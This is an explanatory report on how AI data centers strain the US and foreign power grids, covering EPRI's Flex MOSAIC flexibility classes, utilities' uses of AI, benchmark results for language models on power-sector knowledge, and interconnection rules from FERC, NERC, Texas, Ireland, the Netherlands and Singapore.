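Utilities that want flexibility tend to ask developers what they can offer, and developers answer that it depends on what the utility needs. Irene Danti Lopez of EPRI describes these circular conversations in EPRI Journal's *How a Common Language for Flexibility Can Speed Large Load Interconnection* (2026). EPRI's voluntary classification, Flex MOSAIC, is meant to end them.

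It describes flexibility along four dimensions. Magnitude is how much load the customer can cut, and timing is how much notice it needs. Duration is how long it can hold the cut, and frequency is how often the utility may ask. EPRI combines these into five classes, shown here with the approximate limits that Ratnayake and Rahkonen give:

| Class | Notice | Length of each cut | Use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
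| A: rare peaks | One day | Up to 5 hours | 1% (88 hours) |
| B: frequent peaks | One day | Up to 5 hours | 5% (438 hours) |
| C: prolonged shortages | One day | 24 hours or more | 10% (876 hours) |
| D: fast response | 5 minutes | Up to 2 hours | 8% (701 hours) |
| E: fully responsive | 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% (2,628 hours) |

Classes C and D must also meet the requirements of A and B. When a Class C data center applies for a connection, the utility's engineers could assume in their studies that it will draw less power during a long shortage. They might then find that they can connect it before a new line is ready. A developer who knows the target class early can buy enough land for batteries, which may be impossible to add later.

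Magnitude, or how deep the cuts in each class should be, was the least developed dimension, and EPRI and its partners were still discussing it in June 2026. EPRI's demonstration tool rated a data center as Class A if it could provide 20% flexibility through its computing. Most regions in the model by Johnson and colleagues need cuts of over 90% in the worst hour, so a utility that relied on the class alone could connect too much load. The classes would be far more useful if they included a guaranteed number of megawatts.

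EPRI expected to publish a final version by October. In late November, its website still listed the tool for evaluating a site as "coming soon" and named no utility or regulator that grants faster connections based on a class. More than 50 organizations have signed a letter of support, but EPRI's *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries* describes the framework as non-binding and says EPRI does not set standards. EPRI's *DCFlex Flex MOSAIC Framework* (2026) presents a class as a starting point for discussion between a customer and a utility.

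Utilities can offer flexible connections without Flex MOSAIC. Pacific Gas and Electric, in California, already had a program that connects some customers sooner if they accept limits when the local grid is full. Texas law requires large new customers to take part in demand reductions. Flex MOSAIC could make such arrangements easier to compare, but the first large flexible data centers will probably connect under local terms.

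### Idle chips and long shortages

AI chips are so expensive that owners want to run them all the time. Suppose a 500-megawatt campus costs $10 billion and its equipment lasts five years. The owner then has to recover about $228,000 an hour, or $457 for every megawatt-hour the site could use. This is about nine times a typical wholesale electricity price of $50, so an ordinary discount on the power bill won't persuade the owner to stop. Isaac Barrow of Portland General Electric told Utility Dive that this is why traditional bill credits are too small.

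Bitcoin miners have been much more willing to cut their demand. Norris and colleagues note that one company in Texas earned more in a month from cutting its demand than from mining, and that it shed 95% of its load at times. The bitcoin it mined was worth little more than the electricity it used, which is not true of the output of AI chips.

Accepting cuts makes more sense if it lets the campus connect to the grid earlier. Losing 0.25% of its energy would equal 22 hours of complete shutdown a year and cost about $5 million on the same assumptions. Connecting one year sooner would give it 8,760 more hours of computing. A developer facing a long wait should readily accept that exchange, provided the cuts are that rare.

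Long shortages are harder to handle. The longest cut in the model with 50 gigawatts of new load lasts eight hours. Running the whole 500-megawatt campus on batteries for that long would take 4,000 megawatt-hours of storage, which would cost $800 million at the earlier assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour. For the 43-hour event in the 100-gigawatt case, the batteries would cost $4.3 billion. Owners would save a lot by pausing training and using batteries only for work that can't stop, but a site that mainly handles user requests has less work it can pause.

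Many data centers already have diesel generators for blackouts, and these could cover a long shortage at much lower cost, but they are the dirtiest option. Environmental permits limit how many hours they can run. Rahkonen estimates that running them for the 438 hours of Class B would usually require engines with modern emission controls, which cost 25–50% more to buy and run. Johnson and colleagues expect 550 hours of cuts in the South Atlantic region, more than the 438 hours of Class B.

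If a data center runs its generators for only 20 hours a year, the total pollution is small. But in a cluster such as Northern Virginia's, dozens of sites would start them on the same afternoon, close to people's homes. Gas turbines burn more cleanly, though a developer who buys them for backup joins the same queue as the utilities. Johnson and colleagues point out that buying turbines this way only moves the new generating capacity from the grid to the data center's own land.

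### Who controls the switch

A utility that connects a data center because it has promised to cut its demand has no spare capacity if the cut doesn't come, so the utility wants to be able to force one. Silicon Valley Power, a city-owned utility in California that serves 58 data centers, is preparing a trial with NVIDIA and Emerald AI in which it will monitor the load in real time and send requests to reduce it. Its chief operating officer, Chris Karwick, told Utility Dive that for faster connections the utility must also have complete control of the circuit breaker that supplies the site, a condition he called "non-negotiable."

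Data center owners dislike giving up that control. Emerald AI's system lets the utility decide when to request a cut, but the data center sets its own minimum load. Ratnayake, who sees both sides of the dispute, accepts that utilities have learned not to depend on voluntary cuts. But abruptly disconnecting a site could damage its hardware, and suddenly losing a gigawatt-scale data center would cause the same kind of grid disturbance that ride-through rules are meant to prevent. The breaker is useful as a last resort if the site fails to reduce its load.

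Many data centers also rent space to other companies, so their owners don't control the computers inside. The owners can promise to cut computing only if the tenants have agreed to it, and a tenant may have promised its own customers uninterrupted service. The owners could rely on generators and batteries instead, but these cost more than cutting computing.

Contracts can deal with much of this by specifying the megawatts, notice and length of each cut, requiring regular tests, and letting the utility read the meter directly. The penalty for refusing has to be higher than the value of the computing. For the 500-megawatt campus, a fine of $300 per megawatt-hour would be cheaper than leaving the chips idle, so the owner could ignore the request and pay. Utilities and data centers did not yet have a standard binding agreement of this kind when Utility Dive surveyed them in 2026.

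Some developers are willing to agree to cut their demand when the grid is short. James Kacergis of TeraWulf, which is building a 750-megawatt AI data center, said that nobody seeking large amounts of grid power can now get it for every hour of the year. If one company refuses to be flexible, Kacergis expects a competitor to take its place. Utilities can use that competition to get strict terms, but they have to do so while the data center still needs a connection.

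## Can AI help to run the grid?

The software in the DCFlex trials adjusts a data center's own load. Utilities and grid operators also use AI to forecast demand, study new connections and sort alarms. EPRI may mean these uses when it lists "AI use cases" among APEX's subjects. If these tools save money, time or generating capacity, they could offset part of the strain AI puts on the grid.

### What OPAI has produced

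EPRI launched OPAI, its consortium on AI for the power industry, in March 2025 to coordinate a field it regarded as "still very much the Wild West", according to Latitude Media's *EPRI launches consortium to wrangle the Wild West*. By June 2026 more than 250 organizations had joined, according to Bolo AI (2026), a software company and one of the newest members. More than 120 are utilities or other energy companies, and more than 130 are technology providers, for whom those energy companies are potential customers. The grid operators PJM and MISO (the Midcontinent operator) also belong, as does EPRI's partner Sandia National Laboratories.

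EPRI's *Work Groups* describes how members divide the work. One group develops a language model for the power industry and gathers data to train it. Another collects possible uses of AI, ranks them by value, feasibility and risk, and is responsible for setting up a test environment that protects members' data. A third looks for companies that already use AI on a large scale and writes up what they learned. A small group of utility executives advises all three.

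The collection of uses grew quickly. Tuohy (2025), in *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*, counted 260 and described a survey to sort them. Utilities would rate the priority of each use, and technology companies would say which of their products could support it. EPRI planned to start developing the most wanted uses with members in January 2026.

The industry model has taken longer to reach the public. EPRI built a first set of models with NVIDIA and the AI company Articul8, and POWER Magazine reported in 2025 that they would soon be available for early access. EPRI's Jeremy Renshaw argued that a general model might misinterpret terms such as "islanding" (running part of a grid cut off from the rest) or "black start" (restarting power plants after a blackout without outside electricity). In July 2026, EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* still told readers to "stay tuned"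 for the industry model and for EPRI.AI, an assistant that answers questions by searching EPRI's research library.

EPRI's page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, also had no public datasets that month. In August, the latest consortium meeting listed on EPRI's *Events* page was from December 2025. OPAI may have done more for its members in private, but its main public results so far are a few papers, recorded meetings and a test of how much language models know about electricity.

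### How well language models know the power industry

EPRI published the first results of this test in December 2025. The test had more than 2,100 questions, according to the American Public Power Association. EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) says that 94 experts wrote and reviewed the questions across 35 subjects. The models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then again with web search. Finally, EPRI rewrote some questions so that the models had to give short answers in their own words.

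EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) gives these scores for four models. Hard questions count three times as much as easy ones, and each score is the median of three runs.

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open questions with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
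| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

The average drop from multiple choice to open questions is about 27 points. Lucky guesses can explain only a little of it. If each question had four options, a model that knew 84% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88%:

0.84 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.88

Guessing would then account for about 4 of the 27 points. Models can also recognize a right answer that they would not have produced, or rule out the wrong ones. EPRI rewrote only some of the questions, and those may have been harder than the rest. On expert-level open questions, the best models scored between 46% and 71%. EPRI's summary gives no score for engineers on the same test, so it is hard to judge how poor these scores are.

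Performance also depends on the subject. In early multiple-choice results that Tuohy presented, the models averaged 90% on hard questions about resource adequacy but only 52% on hard questions about outage coordination, which means deciding when lines and plants can shut down for maintenance. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide for a utility that wants help with maintenance schedules.

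All of these models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. EPRI adds new models to an interactive chart as it tests them. The written findings on the same site give no new figures but repeat the 2025 pattern, in which models do worse on hard and open-ended questions and web search helps only slightly. EPRI expects larger gains from connecting models to utilities' own data and tools. This is a better argument for an industry model than Renshaw's, since general models already handle most of the industry's standard knowledge.

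Based on the first results, EPRI Journal advised utilities to start with tasks where mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm, such as drafting and summarizing. Engineers should review anything that affects safety or reliability. But it takes evidence from actual use, rather than a test of knowledge, to show how well a model works with a utility's software or whether an engineer who uses it finishes sooner.

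### Forecasting demand

A utility decides a day or more ahead which power plants to have ready. It wastes money on fuel and staff if it expects too much demand, and has to buy power at short notice if it expects too little, often when everyone else in the region is short too. Because heating and air conditioning depend on the weather, much of the error in a demand forecast comes from the weather forecast it uses.

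Santee Cooper, the largest power provider in South Carolina, is adopting Google's WeatherNext 2 model to reduce that error. WeatherNext predicts the weather with a trained AI model rather than calculating it from the laws of physics, as conventional forecasts do. A speaker at the companies' joint briefing told Utility Dive that physics-based forecasts work well for 24 to 48 hours but become much less accurate after that, so the AI model should help most with plans several days ahead.

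On the coldest winter day, a one-degree temperature error can cost Santee Cooper up to $100,000 an hour, according to Google Cloud (2026). The utility hopes to save up to $3 million a year, equal to 30 hours at that worst-case cost. If so few hours account for most of the savings, they could nearly vanish in a mild winter, and measuring them properly would take several years. Santee Cooper still decides how many plants to run and how much power to buy.

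NextEra, which owns Florida's largest utility, uses an AI tool to choose which plants to run and when to close them for maintenance. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reported that the tool saved customers more than $20 million in 2026. The figure is the company's own and depends on an estimate of what the same plants would have cost to run without the tool.

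Better weather forecasts are little help in predicting data centers' demand, which depends far more on how busy the servers are than on the temperature outside. They also can't help a planner predict which campuses will open by 2030.

### Speeding up interconnection studies

Before a power plant or data center can connect to the grid, engineers have to check its application and then simulate the connection's effects. AI can help with both tasks, but it has made more progress in checking applications.

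PJM uses HyperQ, a tool from Alphabet's Tapestry project, to check whether power plants' applications to connect to the grid meet the requirements and to flag errors. Some applications are 6,000 pages long, and Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* says that the tool does in minutes what normally takes weeks. PJM received more than 800 applications under its new process in April 2026, and by August it had accepted more than 700 into the first round of studies (PJM, 2026). *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted* (PJM, 2026) says that PJM will evaluate HyperQ's effect during that round. Until then, it is unclear how much sooner the plants will connect, because checking documents faster may just move the delay to the next stage.

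The simulations take a lot of computing because planners must check that the grid would survive the loss of any major line or plant. Suppose they test 10,000 possible failures under 20 combinations of weather and demand. That makes 200,000 calculations, which would take 56 hours at one second each. A machine learning model that has learned from earlier calculations might estimate each result in a thousandth of a second. Planners could then run the full calculation only for the worst 1%:

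200,000 × 0.001 s + 2,000 × 1 s = 2,200 s ≈ 37 minutes

The model could rate a serious failure as harmless, and then nobody would run the full calculation for it. To guard against this, planners can recheck a random sample of the cases the model rated harmless, and run the full set of cases before they approve anything.

In December, *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT's research program also includes machine learning for optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest way to run power plants without overloading lines.

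ERCOT needs faster studies. It designed its process for 8–15 requests from large customers each quarter but has received up to 100, according to Energy Central. Each new request can change the results for the others, so engineers repeatedly study the same projects. ERCOT's main remedy is to study requests in batches, which doesn't depend on AI.

MISO's engineers took two years to study one large group of projects, and software from the company Pearl Street reproduced the study in 10 days with largely similar results. The figures come from a 2025 letter by FERC commissioner David Rosner, described by Utility Dive. The comparison may overstate the time saved, since part of the two years probably went into correcting data and dealing with developers who changed their plans. Even small differences in the results could cause disputes, because they can determine which developer pays for a new line.

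EPRI is developing an AI assistant called Raphson to help engineers run grid simulations. An engineer describes the goal, and Raphson proposes a plan for approval. It then sets up batches of simulations, fixes simple problems in the models and writes a report, which the engineer reviews. Raphson is designed for networks with up to 150,000 connection points and has a memory, so that it can reuse what it learned in earlier projects (EPRI, 2026). The memory could also carry a wrong lesson from one study to the next, so Raphson compares new memories with old ones to catch contradictions. EPRI presented these features in March 2026 but gave no figures for accuracy or time saved.

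Even an instant study would not connect a data center without a transformer. Politics can also delay projects. By August 2026, large customers in Texas had requested grid connections totaling an estimated 474 gigawatts, more than twice the January figure. The governor called for an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT delayed its first batch review, according to Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*.

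### Helping operators in the control room

When a line fails, the control room can receive a flood of alarms within seconds. Some come from the original fault, others from its consequences, and a few from faulty sensors that repeatedly switch on and off. Operators must quickly work out what happened and what to do.

EPRI's aLLarMa application lets grid operators ask questions in plain English, such as which voltage alarms are active at one substation. It shows the matching records in a table and a diagram of the equipment, next to an explanation by a language model. Novices can choose longer explanations than experts. In 2026 EPRI added basic suggestions for what to do next, but the operator still takes the action.

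EPRI says that aLLarMa keeps operating data separate from the language model and that its design eliminates hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Keeping the data separate should prevent the model from inventing alarms. The design is less likely to eliminate every error, since a model can still misunderstand a question or explain a correct table badly. EPRI has put a public demonstration online, but a fair test would compare how quickly and accurately operators diagnose the same simulated faults with and without aLLarMa.

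The US Energy Department is paying for similar work under its Genesis Mission, a program that applies AI to science and energy. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the department was funding tools to manage grid operations, speed up interconnection studies and support operators in real time. Public money could help fund tools that no single utility would pay to develop, and independent tests of tools that companies already sell.

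### Why utilities are cautious

In late 2025 Tuohy said the industry had good ideas for using AI but a "generally low level of maturity and adoption." A year later, Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable results were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why."

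This is a serious weakness in an industry that investigates its failures second by second. After the July 2026 loss of load in Virginia, engineers could trace the fault to a badly fastened wire because relays and meters had recorded the sequence. If an operator had followed bad advice from an AI system that kept no such record, the engineers might never have learned why. A utility may also have to justify its decisions to a regulator before it can recover their cost from customers. EPRI plans to build a record of decisions into Raphson partly for this reason.

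Security is another concern. An assistant that can read grid data and start simulations gives attackers a new way in, and a utility that sends its data to an outside AI company depends on that company's defenses. EPRI designed aLLarMa so that a utility can run it on its own computers without an internet connection. Running it this way rules out the strongest commercial models, but EPRI found that the best models anyone can download scored about 81% on its multiple-choice test, close behind the leading commercial models.

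On September 17, 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their rules for using it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The regulator warned of hallucinations, cyberattacks, bias and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. It will compare the utilities' rules with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

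The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. This includes both old statistical forecasts and new language models, although their risks are very different. New York utilities already use AI to predict outages, check drone images for trees near power lines and find spare grid capacity for large customers. A full inventory could give regulators elsewhere a list that includes unadvertised uses of AI, which they rarely get from suppliers.

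### Do the gains match AI's own demand?

The savings of $20 million at NextEra and $3 million at Santee Cooper are in dollars, but the grid's main problem is a shortage of power at certain times and places. As a rough comparison, $20 million buys 0.4 terawatt-hours at $50 per megawatt-hour. EPRI's estimates imply that AI used 27–48 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024, which would cost $1.35–2.4 billion at the same price. To cover that cost, 68 to 120 utilities would each have to save as much as NextEra, one of the largest in the country.

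The comparison gets worse as demand grows. In EPRI's Low scenario, data centers use about 195 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, and that extra electricity is worth almost $10 billion a year. Cheaper operation also does little for resource adequacy. A tool that picks the cheapest plants saves fuel on an ordinary day, but on the hottest afternoon nearly every plant has to run. Better maintenance schedules help more, if they keep plants from being offline when the grid is short of power.

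Connecting power plants faster could help much more. PJM's latest capacity auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. If AI brought fourteen plants into service a year early, and each supplied 500 megawatts, it would remove that shortage for the year. But the studies would have to be the last thing delaying those plants, and many developers are also waiting for turbines, permits or loans. The same tools can also speed up data centers' applications, which would make the shortage worse if data centers connected sooner and power plants didn't.

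EPRI plans to test AI assistants in utilities' daily work and measure how accurate they are, how much staff trust them and how they affect operations. For APEX's members, the most useful results would be the months saved on each connection and the extra megawatts available at peak demand, because members could compare these directly with the load that data centers add.

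## What rules are governments and regulators making?

In its case for APEX, EPRI argues that authorities deal with AI's electricity demand "in silos" and repeat costly mistakes others have already made. Comparing their rules is one way to test this claim. If it is right, different places should have run into the same problems one after another, and their rules should differ for no good reason.

### Who decides what in the United States

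The Federal Power Act puts large data centers under both FERC and the states, since they buy power at retail but may connect directly to high-voltage lines that FERC regulates. States also mostly decide where companies may build power plants and lines. FERC has long had detailed national rules for connecting power plants, but it left the rules for connecting customers largely to utilities and states.

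In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC also write national rules for connecting customers to the grid, starting at 20 megawatts. State regulators had reason to worry, because whoever controls the connection can influence how much a data center pays and how soon it opens.

The division affected PJM's plan to curtail large customers that did not bring matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported in October that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

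FERC can't write reliability standards itself, but it can order NERC to produce one on a particular subject by a certain date. Once FERC has approved a standard, either body can enforce it. These standards also apply in Texas, where the main grid is otherwise mostly outside FERC's authority.

### FERC's orders to the grid operators

On June 18, 2026, FERC responded to Wright's proposal with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, the Midcontinent operator, the Southwest Power Pool, and the operators in California, New York and New England. It gave each operator 60 days to defend its existing rules for large customers or propose better ones. Usually an operator initiates a change to its tariff, and FERC accepts or rejects it.

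FERC wanted the operators to speed up applications and studies, keep the cost of new lines from shifting to other customers, and set terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant. It also asked for new transmission services for flexible customers and a way to study a power plant together with a large customer nearby. Each operator had 30 days to explain how it would ensure enough generation for everyone.

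The orders did not themselves change any tariff, according to the law firm Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted. The orders also left out the utilities that run their own grids in most of the Southeast and much of the West, although developers are building large data centers in both regions.

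FERC decided against a single national rule after reading more than 3,500 pages of public comments. It reasoned that the six regions differ in geography, market design and how far they have already changed their rules. For instance, FERC had already approved the Southwest Power Pool's new way of studying large customers and nearby generation. But Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

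Grid operators filed the main proposals with FERC on November 16, three months after the original deadline. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes five sets of tariff changes. PJM proposed to study large customers and power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible load, customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

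Studying a power plant and a data center together can avoid unnecessary construction. Suppose a 600-megawatt plant and a 500-megawatt data center want to connect at the same substation. If engineers study them separately, they may plan lines that can carry 600 megawatts out for the plant and 500 megawatts in for the data center. When both are running, only 100 megawatts leaves the site. But engineers must also plan for either one stopping. If the plant breaks down, the data center would draw 500 megawatts from the grid, and if the data center disconnects, the plant would send out all 600. A joint study saves money only if the contracts specify what each side must do when the other stops.

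FERC still has to rule on the proposals. Even if it accepts all of them, the United States will have several regional sets of rules, and this proceeding will produce none for areas without a regional operator.

### NERC's standards for computational loads

NERC's standards bind only the companies on its register, such as power plant owners, transmission owners and grid operators. Data centers have not been on the register because they are electricity customers. NERC therefore had to create two new categories, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator (NERC, 2026). "Computational load" covers AI, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centers.

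NERC also had to decide how large a site must be before it has to register. Its first proposal, in April 2026, would have covered sites of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kilovolts, if they had over 1 megawatt of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments*. By August NERC had raised the minimums to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. A site can include several buildings and grid connections, which makes it harder for an owner to avoid registration by dividing a campus.

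The higher threshold spares smaller owners a lot of paperwork. But a hundred data centers of 40 megawatts each, all too small to register, would together draw 4,000 megawatts, slightly more than PJM lost in July 2026. How serious this gap is depends on how many such sites are close together and have similar protection settings.

Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarized the August drafts for ERCOT's working group on large loads. There are three new standards:

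- CLO-001 covers connections. Utilities must set requirements for data centers and study each new one. Owners must provide data for computer models, including how their equipment disconnects and recovers, and update it at least every 13 months.
- CLO-002 covers daily operation. Data centers must send grid operators the information they ask for, follow their instructions, and keep a line of communication open.
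- CLO-003 covers faults. Owners must have a process for setting their protective equipment, and recorders must capture what happens at the site during a disturbance.

These standards would give engineers much of the information they lacked after the losses in Virginia, but would not require a data center to stay connected through a fault. NERC wanted to finish the first standards in 2026, so the drafters included only procedures and left out technical limits that are still changing or may need to vary by region.

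In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the standards by December 31, 2026, and a workplan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC had already planned this timetable, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary deadline gives.

The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October, according to *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026). They still needed approval from NERC's board and then from FERC. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, as Patel reported. The board must have approved the standards by then, because Texas RE's *NERC Computational Load Standards* lists board approval as a condition for filing. Texas RE, which oversees reliability in Texas, estimated that FERC would approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027. They cannot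 bind data centers until FERC approves them.

In the meantime, NERC has relied on a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. Companies must report how they respond to the alert, but the actions it lists are not mandatory standards. NERC (2026) addressed the alert partly to companies that have no data centers yet but could receive a request, and urged them to act before the first request arrives. This is an attempt to keep other regions from repeating Virginia's experience.

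NERC's working group on large loads wants minimum requirements for riding through changes in voltage and frequency, and for how a site's demand recovers afterward. For voltage, it recommends adopting ERCOT's requirements nationwide with some modifications. It also plans to consider separate requirements and start dates for data centers that are already running or have signed connection agreements, which could extend the rules to the existing sites in Virginia.

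PJM was already considering its own ride-through standards in August, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026), and in November it sent FERC a separate proposal. The size of the July loss gives PJM good reason to hurry. But if NERC later chooses different limits, data centers in PJM's territory may have to change their settings twice.

### Texas's law and Maine's failed moratorium

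States can act on matters that FERC and NERC cannot. Texas has unusual freedom because its legislature and state regulator set most of the rules for its main grid. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new customers of 75 megawatts or more. These customers must show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and make a financial commitment. They must also disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw the current one.

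The $100,000 study fee is too small to discourage speculation by itself, since it is 0.001% of the budget for a $10 billion campus. The financial commitment and disclosure should be a stronger deterrent. But a developer can make duplicate requests in Ohio and Georgia without disclosing them to Texas, so the state still can't tell how many of its projects depend on decisions elsewhere.

The law also requires large sites that connect after 2025 to have equipment that allows their load to be cut when ERCOT orders rotating blackouts. Before a shortage gets that bad, ERCOT can tell some of these sites to use their backup generators or reduce demand. Many data center owners resist giving the grid operator this kind of control.

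Texas passed the law when the queue was already long, and the state regulator then had to write detailed rules to carry it out. The queue more than doubled between January and August 2026, so the law had not yet filtered out speculative projects. It is too early to tell whether that will change once developers have to put more money at risk.

In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to block approvals for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, while a council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project planned at a former paper mill in Jay, and the legislature did not override the veto.

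Maine has few large data centers, and supporters of the bill wanted to write rules before requests surged. That would have avoided the situation in Texas, which has hundreds of gigawatts of requests and rules that are still changing. The burden would have fallen on places such as Jay, which had lost a major employer and had a project ready. More often, states have let data centers apply and used special tariffs to limit costs for other customers.

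### Connection rules in Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, about five times their share in the United States. The grid around Dublin could not keep up with demand, and for several years EirGrid offered almost no new connections to data centers there. In December 2025 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, Ireland's energy regulator, set the terms for connections to resume.

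A new data center must provide generation or storage that matches the capacity it requests, on site or nearby. This equipment must take part in the wholesale market, so it can supply the grid as well as the data center. Within six years, the owner must also match at least 80% of the site's yearly demand with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. Owners report their renewable power use and emissions every year.

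These are heavy obligations. Suppose a data center requests 100 megawatts and draws an average of 75. It would use 657,000 megawatt-hours a year, of which 525,600 would have to come from new renewable projects. A wind farm that averages 30% of its maximum output produces 2,628 megawatt-hours a year for each megawatt of capacity, so the owner would need:

525,600 MWh ÷ 2,628 MWh per MW = 200 MW of wind

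The owner would also need 100 megawatts of generation or storage for when there is little wind. This requirement is justifiable on a small island grid because there are few neighboring grids to supply power during a shortage. But the policy may lead data centers to burn more gas at their own sites.

The Netherlands first restricted large data centers through land-use rules. In February 2022 the government temporarily stopped municipalities from allowing data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and have a capacity of 70 megawatts or more. It exempted two areas in the north where such data centers were already concentrated, and later made the restriction permanent. Developers can still apply to build smaller data centers elsewhere, but many parts of the Dutch grid are full.

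The Dutch competition and energy regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, lets grid operators move some customers ahead in the queue for grid access. Priority goes to customers who relieve congestion, such as some battery operators, and to safety services and basic needs such as housing and schools, but not to data centers. A large customer can get access sooner by accepting a contract that guarantees full access for only 85% of the year. The grid operator may restrict the customer's access during the other 1,314 hours, three times as many as in Class B of Flex MOSAIC. Few AI companies could accept that without a lot of backup power.

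Singapore has little land and few renewable resources, so its government chooses which data centers to allow. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, when data centers already used around 7% of the country's electricity. It reopened applications in 2022 with a small competition and awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants the next year. A second competition, announced in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts.

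Applicants in the second round needed a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 or lower. This is the site's total power divided by the power its computers use, so a site with 100 megawatts of computing could use at most 25 megawatts for cooling and everything else. At least half of the electricity had to come from approved green sources. The government also judged what each project would add to the economy. In the United States, by contrast, a utility generally has a duty to serve any customer that meets its published terms.

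The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year on the capacity of that equipment and on their energy and water use, renewable power and waste heat. The European Commission can then calculate how heavily owners use their sites. For example, if a site has 50 megawatts of computing equipment that uses 262,800 megawatt-hours in a year, the equipment averages 30 megawatts, or 60% of its capacity. Forecasters need this kind of figure, but the Commission publishes only totals and averages to protect companies' secrets.

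### Do authorities repeat one another's mistakes?

These cases follow a pattern that supports EPRI. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands each accepted data centers for years, found that they were running out of power, grid capacity or land, and then stopped or restricted new ones while they decided what to allow. Texas, whose officials could have read about all three earlier cases, followed in August 2026 when it delayed its first batch of connection studies.

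They may have repeated it for reasons other than ignorance. A government that turns data centers away early gives up jobs and tax revenue to avoid a problem that may never arrive, and the next state or country may take the project. Knowing more about Dublin would not have removed that pressure. Maine's legislators tried to act early, but one popular project was enough to stop them.

EPRI's claim about isolation is weaker, at least within North America, where the organizations involved follow one another closely even when they disagree. NERC's working group wants to use Texas's voltage requirements as a national model, and Meier presented NERC's drafts to a Texas group while the drafts were still open for comment. Papers from New York's reliability council include NERC's alert and its notices about the new standards. EPRI itself hosts NERC slides from May 2026 with the timetable for the work.

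The rules differ partly because regulators have different legal authority. Ireland and PJM both wanted data centers to bring their own capacity. Ireland could require this because it has one national energy regulator, but in PJM, FERC found that pursuing a similar aim reached into matters under state authority. Studying the Irish policy in detail would not have removed this obstacle for PJM.

| Subject | How the rules compare | Would a common approach help? |
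|---|---|---|
| Staying connected during faults | Texas, Ireland, PJM and NERC are all moving toward requirements | Yes, with limits adjusted to each grid |
| Bringing new power supply | Ireland requires it; FERC rejected most of PJM's plan | Only partly, since grids and legal powers differ |
| Where data centers may go | The Netherlands restricts areas; Singapore limits the total | No, since land and grid capacity are local |
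| What counts as large | 50 MW for NERC, 75 MW in Texas, 70 MW in the Netherlands | Yes, at least for shared statistics |
| Duplicate requests | Texas asks only about requests within the state | Yes, through a shared record of projects |
| Annual energy use | The EU requires reports from 0.5 MW of computing equipment | Yes, with the same measures everywhere |

The thresholds don't have to match. Half a megawatt makes sense for counting energy use but is far too low for a standard on faults that affect a whole region. The problem is that the rules measure size differently. The EU counts the capacity of computing equipment, NERC counts the load of a whole site and also looks at voltage, and the Dutch rule also considers land area. A 60-megawatt data center in Texas would have to register with NERC but would be too small for the main requirements of Senate Bill 6. If every authority published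 capacity, peak load and average load under the same definitions, they could compare results and still set their own limits.

Common data would also help utilities spot duplicate requests. If developers had to give every utility the same ID number for a project, planners in Texas and Ohio could see that they were counting the same campus. Developers would object, because they often hide their plans while buying land. An independent body could keep the names confidential and tell utilities only how many requests belong to the same project.

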